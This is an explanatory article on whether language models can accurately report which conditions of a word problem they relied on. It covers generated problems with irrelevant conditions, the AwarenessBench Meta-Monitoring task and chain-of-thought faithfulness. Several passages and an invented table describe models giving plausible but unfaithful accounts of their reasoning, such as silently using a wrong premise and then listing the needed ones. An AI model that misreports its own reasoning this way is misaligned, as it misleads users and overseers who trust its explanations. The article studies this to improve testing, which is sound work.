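# Can language models tell which premises they relied on? Testing with irrelevant conditions

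## What it means to have relied on a premise

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can solve a reasoning problem and, when asked, explain how they solved it. The model generates both the solution and the explanation as text, and the explanation can be wrong even when the solution is right. Researchers have started to test these explanations on problems small enough to check.

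In one test of this kind, the model solves a problem made up of numbered statements, only some of which the solution needs. The tester then asks the model to list the statements it used and compares that list with an answer key. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of tests of language models' cognitive abilities, includes such a task under the name Meta-Monitoring, defined as "the capacity to track and articulate one's own reasoning".

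Saying that a model "used" a statement can mean that the correct solution requires the statement, that the model wrote it into its working, or that the model would have answered differently had the statement been different. These usually coincide on an easy problem, so they are easy to confuse.

### A problem with five conditions

The problem below is adapted, with simpler names, from one about campuses and supermarkets that Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) print in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*:

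1. A is 3.
2. D is 4.
3. B is 1 more than A.
4. E is the sum of A, B and C.
5. C is 4 times B.

What is C?

A is 3, so B is 4, so C is 16. (The original keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so its answer is 1.) Each numbered statement is a condition, or premise. The correct solution uses only conditions 1, 3 and 5. Conditions 2 and 4 are useless, meaning that the correct solution doesn't need them. The research literature also calls useless conditions distractors, or irrelevant context. Condition 2 has no connection to anything else in the problem. Condition 4 is more tempting to use because it mentions C, but a solver must already know C to work out E.

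The needed set, G, contains the conditions on the path to the correct solution, which here are 1, 3 and 5. G stands for "gold", the field's usual term for an answer key. It depends only on the problem, so it is the same for every solver.

The written-use set, W, contains the conditions that appear in the model's written solution, so anyone who can read the solution can find W. Most current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle whose short sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get a perimeter of 30 cm.

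The influential set, I, contains the conditions that, when altered, change the model's answer by more than resampling does. Finding them takes an experiment, in which the tester might change "A is 3" to "A is 5" and pose the problem again. The comparison with resampling is needed because models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same unaltered problem can get different answers when posed twice.

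The reported set, R, is the list the model gives when the tester asks which conditions it used.

In a clean run all four sets are 1, 3 and 5. The table gives six invented runs in which they aren't, one for each pair of sets. Every run ends with the correct answer, 16.

| Invented run | Pair that differs | G | W | I | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model finds C, goes on to work out that E is 23, then answers 16. It lists everything it wrote down. | G and W | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
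| The working again includes E, but the list leaves out condition 4. | W and R | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 |
| The working never touches E, but the list includes condition 4 anyway. | G and R | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| The model writes that C is 4 times D, which makes 16, and lists what it wrote. | G and I | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 5 | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| The working looks normal, but the model has memorised the answer and gives 16 even after the tester changes the numbers. | W and I | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | none | 1, 3, 5 |
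| The model multiplies D by 4 without writing anything down, answers 16, and then lists the needed conditions. | I and R | 1, 3, 5 | none | 2, 5 | 1, 3, 5 |

Two of these runs depend on B and D both equaling 4, a coincidence also present in the original problem. A model that mistakenly uses D instead of B still gets the right answer. Its answer becomes 28 if the tester changes D to 7, but stays the same if the tester changes A.

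Now suppose the tester has only the answer key and the model's list. The model that lists 2 and 5 describes its own bad route accurately but scores badly, because it names only one of the three needed conditions and adds a useless one. The model that took the same route silently and then listed 1, 3 and 5 gets full marks. This scoring ranks the inaccurate report above the accurate one, so it is a poor measure of whether a model can tell what it relied on.

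### Faithful reports and plausible ones

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who took the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations from Herman (2017) and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019). An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. A faithful list of premises comes close to the set I, while a plausible list comes close to the set G, because a reader who has solved the problem expects the list to include the needed conditions.

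Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the explanation that comes with it for the program's actual reasoning. The judge would be warier of an implausible explanation.

They also advise against using human-made answer keys to measure faithfulness, because such keys reflect what a model *should* do. In the tests described here, a program can produce the key, which removes human taste. But the objection still applies, because G records the right way to solve the problem and the model may have solved it some other way. They recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. A list of conditions can be partly faithful, for example by being right about four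 conditions and wrong about the fifth.

A tester could sometimes read the chain of thought instead of running the experiment, but W is an uncertain guide to I. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates a triangle's third side as 16, then adds the correct length, 13, in a later step without ever correcting the error. Someone who followed the written steps literally would not arrive at the model's answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes the general point that the written reasoning may be a valid path to the solution without being the computation that the model performed.

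Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from this. Many findings of unfaithfulness come from experiments that add a hint to the prompt, observe that it changes the answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that omitting something is different from misdescribing it, because a computation spread across a network won't fit into a step-by-step account. It also reports experiments in which a chain of thought carried part of a hint's effect on the answer without mentioning the hint. Barez and colleagues accept some of this. Their definition requires a faithful explanation to identify the causally important factors and how they relate, but not to recount every internal operation.

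The objection has less force against a list of used conditions, because the model was asked for all of them, whereas nobody asked it to show all its working in a chain of thought. The model also has only five short statements to choose from, so lack of room doesn't justify omitting one that affected the answer.

### Why people want the list

People use a model's stated reasons to decide whether to accept its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a study in which participants thought aloud while answering factual questions with ChatGPT's help. The explanations, sources and inconsistencies in its responses seemed to affect how much participants relied on it. One participant said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, the more they could rely on it.

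*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested how explanations affect users who cannot verify a model's answers themselves. Showing these users the model's reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards, made them more willing to accept its answers. That would be sensible if explanations got worse when answers did, but the effect held for wrong answers as well as right ones.

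Researchers also rely on stated reasons. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers that work with chain of thought, and found that 217 based a central claim on the assumption that the chain accurately describes a model's reasoning. The share was higher among the medical papers (14 of 35), though that sample is small.

A list of used conditions is short and easy to check line by line, but it is an unreliable remedy because it can omit the number that produced the answer. In the last run in the table, the listed conditions 1, 3 and 5 are all true and do give 16, so a reader who checks them approves the answer. The answer actually came from D, which the reader had no reason to look at. If D had been a typing error, the same list would have accompanied a wrong answer.

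### What people can report about their own reasons

Self-monitoring means keeping track of one's own reasoning. Psychologists divide metacognition into monitoring and control, which means acting on what monitoring reveals, for instance by switching to another method. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) warn that "metacognition" has no settled meaning for language models, and that many papers apply it to any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output. The list test concerns only monitoring, specifically whether a model has a record, or something that functions as one, of which conditions it used to reach its answer.

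Psychologists have argued for decades over whether people have such a record. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reported a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it had affected their choice, virtually all said no. Position was therefore in the influential set but not in the reported one, though the experimenters conceded that some people may have denied its effect only to avoid looking foolish.

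Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked why they made a choice often answer from a general theory of what plausibly causes such choices, rather than from memory of their own thinking. Because the theory is often correct, their reports are often correct too, so a correct report is weak evidence that the person introspected.

This carries over closely to word problems. The plausible causes of the answer 16 are the conditions that lead to 16, and a solver with no record of its own reasoning could identify them by rereading the problem. This method, which we can call fresh analysis, would produce the same list as self-monitoring on most runs.

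Three years later, Ericsson and Simon (1980) published the best-known defence of verbal reports, *Verbal Reports as Data*. They argued that people report reliably on what they attended to, provided they are asked while the information is still in short-term memory, and that wrong reports arise when people are asked about something they never attended to and have to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that in many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed, the experimenters asked too late, or asked in a way that let people answer without remembering anything.

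Ericsson and Simon also argued that it proves little when someone who has just solved a problem agrees that they used subgoals. But if the person immediately describes a particular subgoal, and it fits the other evidence of how they solved the problem, the report is hard to explain unless they remember. A model's list of conditions falls somewhere in between, because it is specific but could be made up from the problem text alone.

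The interpretation of the stocking experiment is still disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) contends that sceptics have tested introspection on the wrong target, because a stocking's position is a cause of the decision, not part of the process of deciding. The same defence could be made for a model whose answer shifts with an irrelevant condition that was never a step in its reasoning. Whether the defence succeeds depends on whether the tester meant "used" to cover any cause of the answer or only steps in the reasoning, so it helps to settle this before asking. A person checking an answer will usually care about the causes.

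Comparing people's reports with outside observers' guesses can test whether a correct report draws on anything private. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described by nine attributes, and then say how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. For the average participant, the correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another; for choices between films it was 0.57. Those correlations alone don't contradict Nisbett and Wilson's view, since people might have inferred their weights from watching themselves choose. So the researchers showed each person's choices to outside observers, paid them for accuracy, and asked them to name the weights. The observers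 were less accurate than the people who had made the choices.

That gap is evidence of privileged access, which means knowing something about one's own processing that an outsider with the same information could not infer as well. For a language model, the outsider would be another reader, human or machine, who sees the same problem and written solution and has to guess the list.

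## Building problems with useless conditions

Researchers first padded problems with useless information to see whether models could ignore it. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and added an irrelevant sentence to each. They tested Codex and GPT-3.5, two OpenAI models of the time, on the resulting dataset, GSM-IC. The added sentence made the models fail problems they had solved without it. Including irrelevant sentences in the prompt's worked examples helped, as did sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer.

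GSM-IC showed that models are distractible, but Yang and colleagues point out that each problem has only one useless sentence and a short chain of reasoning, and that the experimenter can't control how the useless sentence connects to the rest of the problem. The solutions are free text, so a person has to read them to find out where the reasoning went wrong. Having one useless sentence per problem also limits the list test, because a model has only one chance to list something it shouldn't.

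### From a graph to a word problem

Yang and colleagues wrote GSM-DC (Grade School Math with Distracting Context), a generator that creates problems from scratch. Li and colleagues used it to make the 200 problems in their Meta-Monitoring task.

The program builds a graph of quantities and writes the sentences last. Each node is a quantity, such as the number of Zion Markets in a science park. An arrow from one node to another means a solver needs the first quantity to work out the second. The arrows never form a loop, so no quantity depends on itself. The designer sets the number of reasoning steps, the maximum number of arrows and the number of useless conditions.

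Next, the program determines the solution path with a topological sort, which orders the quantities so that each one comes after everything it depends on. The path consists of the quantities that lead to the one in the question, in that order. Sometimes more than one order works, but every valid order contains the same quantities.

The program then adds useless conditions, using the paper's Algorithm 1. It takes quantities that are not on the path and either gives each one a fixed number of its own, like D in the five-condition problem above, or computes it from quantities already in the graph, like E. No arrow runs from a new quantity back to the path, so the useless conditions don't change the answer. Useless quantities can depend on each other, however, and form long chains that never reach the answer. One of the paper's sample problems places two needed sentences among fourteen useless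 ones.

(Anyone rebuilding the generator should add a stopping rule. Followed literally, the published pseudocode keeps adding batches until no unused quantity remains, whereas the text and the worked example stop at the chosen number.)

Finally, the program turns the graph into English. It names each quantity using a set of nested categories, in which campuses contain supermarkets or backpacks contain stationery. It then writes one sentence per quantity from a template ("equals 3", "equals 1 more than"), shuffles the useless sentences in with the needed ones, and puts the question at the end.

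The same process produces the answer key. Each quantity is defined by exactly one sentence, so there is only one way to work out the answer, and the needed sentences are the ones that define the quantities used in the solution. Nobody has to judge which conditions were relevant. An ordinary school problem, by contrast, may allow two routes to the answer that use different facts. The program can also produce as many new problems as the tester wants.

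GSM-DC takes its names and templates from iGSM, an earlier generator that Ye and colleagues published in 2024. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how iGSM works and reports its creators' estimate of more than 90 trillion distinct solution templates, not counting variations in names and numbers. A model is therefore unlikely to have memorised a particular problem, though it may well have learned the format.

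In the example problem, the solver must find how many organs a salt marsh has, given the number of manatees in it, the numbers of two kinds of organ in each manatee, and a useless fact about walruses. The solver must add the two organ counts and multiply the sum by the number of manatees. No sentence states the total number of organs per manatee, but it follows from the way the categories nest. The solution path therefore has five quantities, but only the three stated in sentences can appear in a list of conditions.

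### Choosing the useless conditions

The number of useless conditions to include depends on the purpose of the test. If a problem has eight needed conditions and two useless ones, a model that lists all ten is right about eight of them without having tracked which ones it used. Adding more useless conditions makes that strategy fail, but it also makes the model more likely to get the answer wrong, and Li and colleagues score the list only when the answer is right. They chose problems with eight to twelve conditions, at least one of them useless, and set the generator's difficulty to medium. They explain that easier problems might give the model too little reasoning to report on, and that harder ones might leave weaker models such as GPT-4 with few correct answers.

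If "medium" there means what it means in Yang and colleagues' paper, useless conditions are a small minority in most of these problems. The paper's medium level has two or three of them when the solution takes four to eight steps. The levels vary with the length of the solution because the program caps the size of the graph, so a longer path leaves less room for anything else. "Hard" means at least five useless conditions in a two-step problem but only two or more in a sixteen-step one. A tester who wants to know whether models struggle with long solutions or with useless conditions should set the number of each separately and ignore the labels. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) does this for logic puzzles, where the total number of clauses includes both those that settle the answer and those that don't.

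Useless conditions can be isolated from the needed ones or connected to them. Isolated ones keep the answer key unambiguous, because a solver has no reason to use them. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a benchmark of chained logical rules, uses distractor rules of this kind, which share nothing with the chain leading to the answer. But a solver can also dismiss them without solving anything, by noticing that their names appear nowhere else. To see that a connected condition is useless, the solver has to trace the problem back from the question, and some solvers will work it out before discovering that they don't need it. This is useful in a test of self-monitoring, because an accurate report would then have to include that detour, which the tester can't predict from the key alone. GSM-DC can produce both kinds in one problem, so the tester can compare how often the model wrongly lists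 each kind among the premises it used.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that as distractors become more similar to the question, models reason for longer and get more answers wrong. Longer distractors did not have the same effect on the amount of reasoning, so the models seem to have been checking material that looked relevant. *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of questions about graphs buried in very long texts, found that the type of padding had no obvious effect on accuracy. GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 41% and 50% across five types, including essays, code and Wikipedia. Both results would make sense if distractors harm models by resembling the question, though the tasks are too different to prove it.

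In GSM-DC, useless conditions resemble needed ones by design. Names have two parts, so a useless condition about the Engineering Campus's T&T Supermarket shares half its name with a needed one about the Arts Campus's T&T Supermarket. The designer can't easily vary this resemblance independently. A good model for doing so is the control condition in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026), a study of Llama-3.3-70B. Alongside problems with a tempting but irrelevant clause, the study used versions with a neutral clause of the same length containing the same numbers. If the tempting clause does more harm than the neutral one, extra length and stray numbers can't explain the difference.

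The order of the conditions is the easiest thing to control. If the needed ones came first, or in the order of the solution, a model could list them by position. Shuffling prevents this and seems to reduce accuracy very little. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT and Qwen models descriptions of who stands in front of whom in a line. Shuffling the sentences changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Reversing the sentences, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy", lowered accuracy by a further 9 points for GPT-4.1 and 11 for GPT-5. A tester can therefore shuffle conditions freely but should be careful about rewording them.

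Greater depth gives the model more needed conditions to keep track of, provided it can't skip any. In Jiang and Zhai's problems, it can skip most of them. Each problem describes a line of up to 1,024 people by comparing neighbours, and the question is always about the two people at the ends. A solver who works this out can answer from one sentence about either of them, so it would be a mistake to call all 1,023 comparisons in the longest problems "needed". GSM-DC normally prevents this kind of shortcut because each number is used to calculate the next, with an exception described below.

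### How useless conditions affect solving

In 2025, Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems of two to five steps with between 1 and 15 useless conditions. On five-step problems, increasing the number of useless conditions from 1 to 15 lowered step accuracy from 43% to 19% for xAI's Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each percentage is based on 100 problems. The models had the help of five worked examples and a background section that specified which quantities could depend on which.

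Step accuracy counts a solution only if every equation in it is correct and refers only to quantities already defined, so a single error makes it fail even when the final answer is right. Final answers were correct more often than the full working was. This complicates the list test, because filtering for correct answers can keep problems where the model's working was wrong.

Bad arithmetic accounts for some of the failures, but it can't explain all of the harm that distractors do. In *DAGGER* (2026), GPT-4.1 solved Bangla word problems with added distractors by writing short programs, which did the arithmetic. Between 94% and 96% of the programs ran, but a program can run and still use the wrong quantities. This method did significantly worse than the paper's own, in which the model first lays the problem out as a graph.

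It is less certain whether useless conditions reduce accuracy more on deeper problems. Yang and colleagues say they do, and describe the error rate as roughly proportional to a power of the number of useless conditions, with exponents for Grok-3-Beta of 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step ones. But an exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by about 3.8 between 1 and 15 useless conditions, while the accuracies quoted above imply that the error rate rises from 57% to 81%, a factor of only 1.4. The accuracies are safer to rely on than the fitted exponent.

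*Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher, 2025) found that the loss of accuracy depended little on the number of steps in a problem's solution. The study added several kinds of text to GSM8K problems and gave them to thirteen models, most of them from 2024. The most extreme version filled up to 90% of the space available for the prompt with Wikipedia pages, financial documents and news, introduced as context the model might find useful. GPT-4o's correct answers fell by 62.5%, but those of o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, fell by under 4%. Unrelated documents don't connect to the steps of a solution as GSM-DC's extra quantities do, which may be why the number of steps mattered so little here. Each experiment also used only 56 problems.

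Training on problems with useless conditions can make a model much better at solving them. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 30,000 of their problems. When trained on clean problems, it reached 82% step accuracy on clean tests of familiar length but only 36% on tests with useless conditions. When trained on problems with many useless conditions, it reached 82% and 78% on the same tests. But when solutions were longer than any in training, even the model trained with useless conditions reached only about 19% on tests that contained them. A tester therefore can't treat good performance on GSM-DC as a sign of general resistance to distraction, especially if the model has seen problems in this format.

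The 2025 percentages are a poor guide to current models, and experiments from 2026 had mixed results. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) reports the most discouraging ones. It tested 38 models on sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason by default lost as much accuracy as models that can't reason. The models also tended to rate the padded problems as easier while getting more of them wrong, which is a failure of self-monitoring, though a different kind from listing the wrong conditions.

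These problems were hard even without the passage, with an average accuracy of 59%. On easier problems, newer models can appear unaffected by extra material. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted superfluous steps into reasoning that models then had to continue, and GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 99% or 100% accuracy. However, this test added steps to a solution rather than conditions to a problem.

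Average accuracy can also stay steady while many individual answers change. When Jiang and Zhai added sentences about unrelated people to their problems, GPT-5-mini's overall accuracy hardly changed, but 14.8% of its answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right. Some answers would have changed even if they had posed the same problem twice, because they let the models sample their answers. Comparing several attempts at each problem with and without the added sentences would separate the effect of those sentences from chance.

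None of these experiments uses GSM-DC's interlocking quantities, so they don't show how current models would score on it. Scores would probably be much higher now, because Grok-3-Beta and GPT-4.1 were following a fixed solution format, and extended reasoning has since greatly improved results on comparable tasks. In Jiang and Zhai's study, GPT-5.4 answered 77% of the ordering questions correctly with reasoning switched off and 99.9% with high reasoning effort.

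When a model solves more problems, testers have more correct answers to ask about in the list test, but the test also becomes less informative. If a model goes straight to the answer every time, the conditions it needs, the ones it writes down and the ones that influence its answer are all the same. Testers of strong models therefore need longer problems, with more connected distractors than the medium setting seems to provide.

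### Arithmetic modulo 5

GSM-DC keeps its numbers small by working modulo 5, which means using remainders after division by 5, so every value is from 0 to 4 and 3 minus 4 becomes 4. Yang and colleagues explain this to the models in the prompt and give examples. Even so, in one sample solution GPT-4o-mini picks all the right quantities in the right order, then calculates 3 minus 4 as 0 and gets the wrong answer. A tester who scores reports only after correct answers would discard this model's list, even though it chose exactly the right conditions.

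The opposite error, choosing too small a modulus, is also common. With five possible answers, a model that guesses at random is right one time in five. A smaller modulus also produces more coincidences like the one between B and D in the five-condition problem, so more wrong routes get through the filter.

The modulus causes more trouble if the prompt doesn't explain it. Li and colleagues don't mention it in their account of how they built their problems or in their sample problem. If their answer key follows GSM-DC's arithmetic and the prompt doesn't explain it, a model that calculates normally will be marked wrong on most problems with larger answers. The problems marked correct would be those whose ordinary answer lies between 0 and 4, a strange sample to draw conclusions from. If the prompt does explain the arithmetic, the only remaining concerns are guessing and coincidence. Anyone reusing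 the test should check which arithmetic the answer key and prompt use before interpreting a score, or avoid the issue by generating problems in ordinary arithmetic, which current models handle easily at this size.

### Conditions that matter by their silence

GSM-DC's prompt includes a second rule, that "what is not mentioned does not exist". If no sentence mentions a kind of supermarket on a campus, the campus has none of that kind. The rule is necessary for the unstated totals described earlier, because a solver can add up a manatee's organs only by assuming that the problem mentions all of them.

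Li and colleagues' sample problem shows what this does to the idea of using a condition. It has eight conditions, of which they print four. In plainer English:

- Condition 1: a Compression Backpack contains 3 watercolour paints.
- Condition 2: a Physics Lab contains 4 Duffle Backpacks.
- Condition 3: a Trekking Backpack contains 4 times as many gouache paints as a Compression Backpack contains stationery items.
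- Condition 8: the University of Green Hills has as many Physics Labs as a Geology Lab has Backpacking Packs.

The question is how many stationery items a Trekking Backpack contains. Suppose conditions 4 to 7 don't involve stationery in either backpack. Then the Compression Backpack's only stationery is its 3 watercolour paints, so the Trekking Backpack has 12 gouache paints. These are its only stationery, so the answer is 12, or 2 modulo 5. Only conditions 1 and 3 are needed.

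But the solver can be sure of this only after reading the other six conditions, since any of them might have added something to one of the backpacks. If condition 2 had put 4 watercolour paints in the Trekking Backpack, the answer would have been 16. A model that reads condition 2 and rules it out as irrelevant has in one sense used it, to establish that the total is complete. If the model lists condition 2 for that reason, its report is accurate but is a mistake according to the key.

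The ambiguity also affects the experimental definition. Changing the 4 in condition 2 to a 3 doesn't change the answer, but changing what condition 2 is about can, so whether the condition counts as influential depends on which changes the tester allows. Allowing only changes to numbers gives a clear definition that matches the key. The question to the model then has to match that definition too, for instance by asking which conditions supplied a number or relationship used in the answer. A designer can also avoid the ambiguity by asking only about quantities that have their own sentences and by keeping unstated totals out of the solution path, as the five-condition problem does.

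The same rule can make needed conditions irrelevant. One of Yang and colleagues' sample problems asks how many organs there are in a tropical dry forest. Its four conditions concern the organs of a hippopotamus, the number of hippopotamuses in another forest and the number of rhinoceroses in this one. The reference solution uses all four to find the number of rhinoceroses, then multiplies it by the number of organs in a rhinoceros. No sentence mentions a rhinoceros's organs, so the number of organs per rhinoceros is 0, and the answer is 0 however many rhinoceroses there are.

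All four conditions are on the solution path, but changing any of their numbers leaves the answer at 0. A clever solver would notice that the rhinoceroses have no organs, skip the calculation and name only the condition that mentions rhinoceroses. Graded against the key, that solver would lose points for leaving out the other three conditions, even though they had no effect on its answer.

Such cases may not be rare. Puduppully and colleagues found that always answering 0 would be right on about 15% of their iGSM problems, compared with about 4% if answers were spread evenly, since the arithmetic is modulo 23. They attribute this partly to zeros carrying through multiplications. A designer can remove these problems automatically by having the program change the number in each needed condition, recalculate the answer, and discard any problem whose answer never changes.

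## Asking the model which conditions it used

In AwarenessBench's Meta-Monitoring task, the model solves one of the 200 generated problems and is then asked, "Please list all conditions from the problem that were used to solve it." The conditions are numbered, so the model can reply with just their numbers. It should name every condition it used and no others, and Li and colleagues count the list only when the model solved the problem correctly.

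They tested 18 models and scored one attempt per problem. For models without extended reasoning, they set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 to get the most stable results. They ran reasoning models at medium effort where that setting was available.

A tester can't know from a single list whether the model would name the same conditions again. One easy way to check is to save the conversation after the solution and ask for the list several times from that point, with some randomness switched on. Since the solution is identical each time, any differences between the lists come from how the model reports the conditions.

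### What the model can see when it answers

A language model normally keeps only the conversation itself from one turn to the next. If its solution is still there, the model can reread it to find which conditions it wrote down, as any other reader could. It can still make mistakes, especially when a long solution shortens names or merges two conditions into one line, but these would be reading errors and would reveal little about self-monitoring.

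In one of their other tasks, Li and colleagues ask how confident a model is in an answer, and keep its earlier reasoning in the conversation. In another, they ask whether the model knows how to solve a problem, but use a separate dialogue so that the reasoning and answer it has just produced can't influence its judgement. They call both of these tasks "multi-round", and Meta-Monitoring too, so we can't tell from the label whether the model could see its solution during Meta-Monitoring. But a question about which conditions "were used" presupposes a solution, so it would be most natural to ask it in the same conversation, where the model can see that solution.

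Reasoning models complicate this, because the software that runs them often removes the chain of thought before the next turn and keeps only the reply. Li and colleagues don't say how much of the chain of thought their reasoning models could see when asked for the list. The amount may also have varied between models, because they ran some models on their own machines and accessed others through the developers or cloud companies.

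Suppose a model works out the useless quantity E in its chain of thought but leaves it out of its reply. If the software removes the chain of thought before the model is asked which conditions it used, the model's context contains only a solution that uses conditions 1, 3 and 5, and the model lists those. A tester with the full chain of thought would mark condition 4 as missing, but nothing left in the context shows that the model used it. Anyone comparing reasoning models with other models should therefore record exactly what text each model had available when it answered. The same applies to comparisons with people. Li and colleagues allowed their human participants pen and paper, so the participants could have consulted their own notes.

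A tester can also remove the model's working, leaving only the problem and the final answer. The model then can't find the conditions it used by reading its working, but it also loses the record that self-monitoring would need. If it still lists the conditions correctly, it must have worked them out by analyzing the problem again, perhaps with the answer as a clue.

Telling the model to answer without writing any working is a different kind of test, because the calculation then takes place inside the network as it processes the problem. The network can use those internal results in later turns as long as the problem stays in the conversation, so self-monitoring could reveal something that isn't written down. However, the problems would probably have to be much shorter.

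In a new conversation that contains only the problem, the tester has to ask which conditions are needed rather than which ones the model used, because it hasn't solved anything yet. The result is useful for comparison because it measures how well the model can identify the needed conditions by fresh analysis alone.

### Asking before or during the solution

Asking before the model starts work also rules out self-monitoring, since there is no reasoning to report yet. Researchers have used questions at this stage to help the model ignore what it doesn't need. *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions* (Wu, Shen and Jiang, 2024) does this with a method called I3C. In the paper's example, Steve is 5 feet 6 inches tall, he grows 6 inches, Mary is 5 feet tall, and the model must find Steve's height in inches.

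I3C first splits the problem into conditions with at most one quantity each. A small language model called SimCSE then turns the question and each condition into vectors of 1,024 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. I3C measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It flags a condition as possibly irrelevant if its similarity to the question, or its average similarity to the other conditions, is below 0.5.

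In the example, this flags Mary's height but also Steve's growth, which is needed for the answer. The program therefore asks a large language model, separately for each flagged condition, whether it is relevant to solving the problem. It then puts the replies at the start of the prompt, tells the model to ignore the irrelevant conditions, and has it solve the problem.

The method worked well on models of its time. Wu and colleagues tested it on two sets of problems from GSM-IC, the dataset that adds one irrelevant sentence to each problem. Adding the relevance judgements to a prompt with handwritten worked examples raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on one set and 7.8 on the other. A fuller version reached 96.0% and 94.1%, 11.7 and 11.1 points above the strongest earlier method that used worked examples. This version also selected especially confusing problems as its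 worked examples, so its gains can't be attributed to the relevance judgements alone.

These gains show that asking about relevance first can change how the model solves the problem. A tester who wants to use the list test to study ordinary solving has to ask afterwards, and shouldn't mention the question in the original prompt, since that may lead the model to write a tidier solution.

A model may also label a condition irrelevant and then use it. In the five-condition problem, it could dismiss condition 2 and still multiply D by 4. The answer would still be right, so the contradiction wouldn't lower the model's accuracy. When I3C fails, accuracy also can't show whether the model labeled a condition wrongly, ignored a correct label, or made an arithmetic mistake. To separate these cases, the tester has to compare the labels with the conditions used in the written solution.

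The tester could instead ask while the model is solving the problem, for example by having it cite each condition by number as it uses it. This follows Ericsson and Simon's advice to collect reports while the information is still fresh. But the citations become part of the written solution, so the tester no longer has a separate report to compare with it. Having to cite conditions may also make the model more careful than usual.

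*Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models* describes a related training method. While the model answers a question, it predicts its chance of success, the length of its solution and keywords for the concepts it will use. The training rewards accurate predictions as well as correct answers. A model could learn to make good predictions by monitoring itself or by learning what each type of problem usually requires.

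### A list or a question about each condition

When a model writes an open-ended list of the conditions it used, an omission may mean either that it assessed the condition as unused or that it didn't assess it at all. With a yes/no question about each condition, like the ones in I3C, the model has to give an answer for every condition.

Asking about each condition separately draws attention to it and may suggest that it was important. A model that tends to say yes will seem to have used almost every condition. The tester can measure this tendency by asking about a few conditions that don't appear in the problem, since the model can't have used those. Asking each question in a separate copy of the conversation keeps the model from adjusting later answers to fit earlier ones.

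Nisbett and Wilson used both approaches in their stocking experiment, first asking an open question about reasons and then asking directly about the stockings' position. The same order works here, because once the model has been asked about condition 4 by name, a free list is no longer spontaneous.

### "Used", "needed" and "influenced"

AwarenessBench asks the model which conditions "were used", without saying by whom. A model can reasonably take this to mean the conditions anyone would use to solve the problem, and answer without considering its own solution. Li and colleagues use both meanings. They describe the task as listing the valid conditions the model uses, but their answer key contains the necessary conditions. They also treat a mistake about which conditions were relevant as a sign of poor self-monitoring.

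More specific questions have different correct answers, as the table shows for two of the invented runs from the five-condition problem.

| Question to the model | Correct list if it also worked out E | Correct list if it multiplied D by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Which conditions does a correct solution need? | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Which conditions appear in your written solution? | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 5 |
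| Which conditions, if altered, would have changed your answer? | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 5 |

The first question tests understanding of the problem, and the model can answer the second from the transcript if the solution is visible. The third asks the model to predict what it would have done with an altered problem, which is harder than remembering. The model might make that prediction by solving the altered problem from scratch.

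"Which conditions influenced you?" is a vaguer version of the third question, because a model might include a condition that it only spent time ruling out. Specifying the change, such as a different number, avoids this.

### Can the surrounding words change the report?

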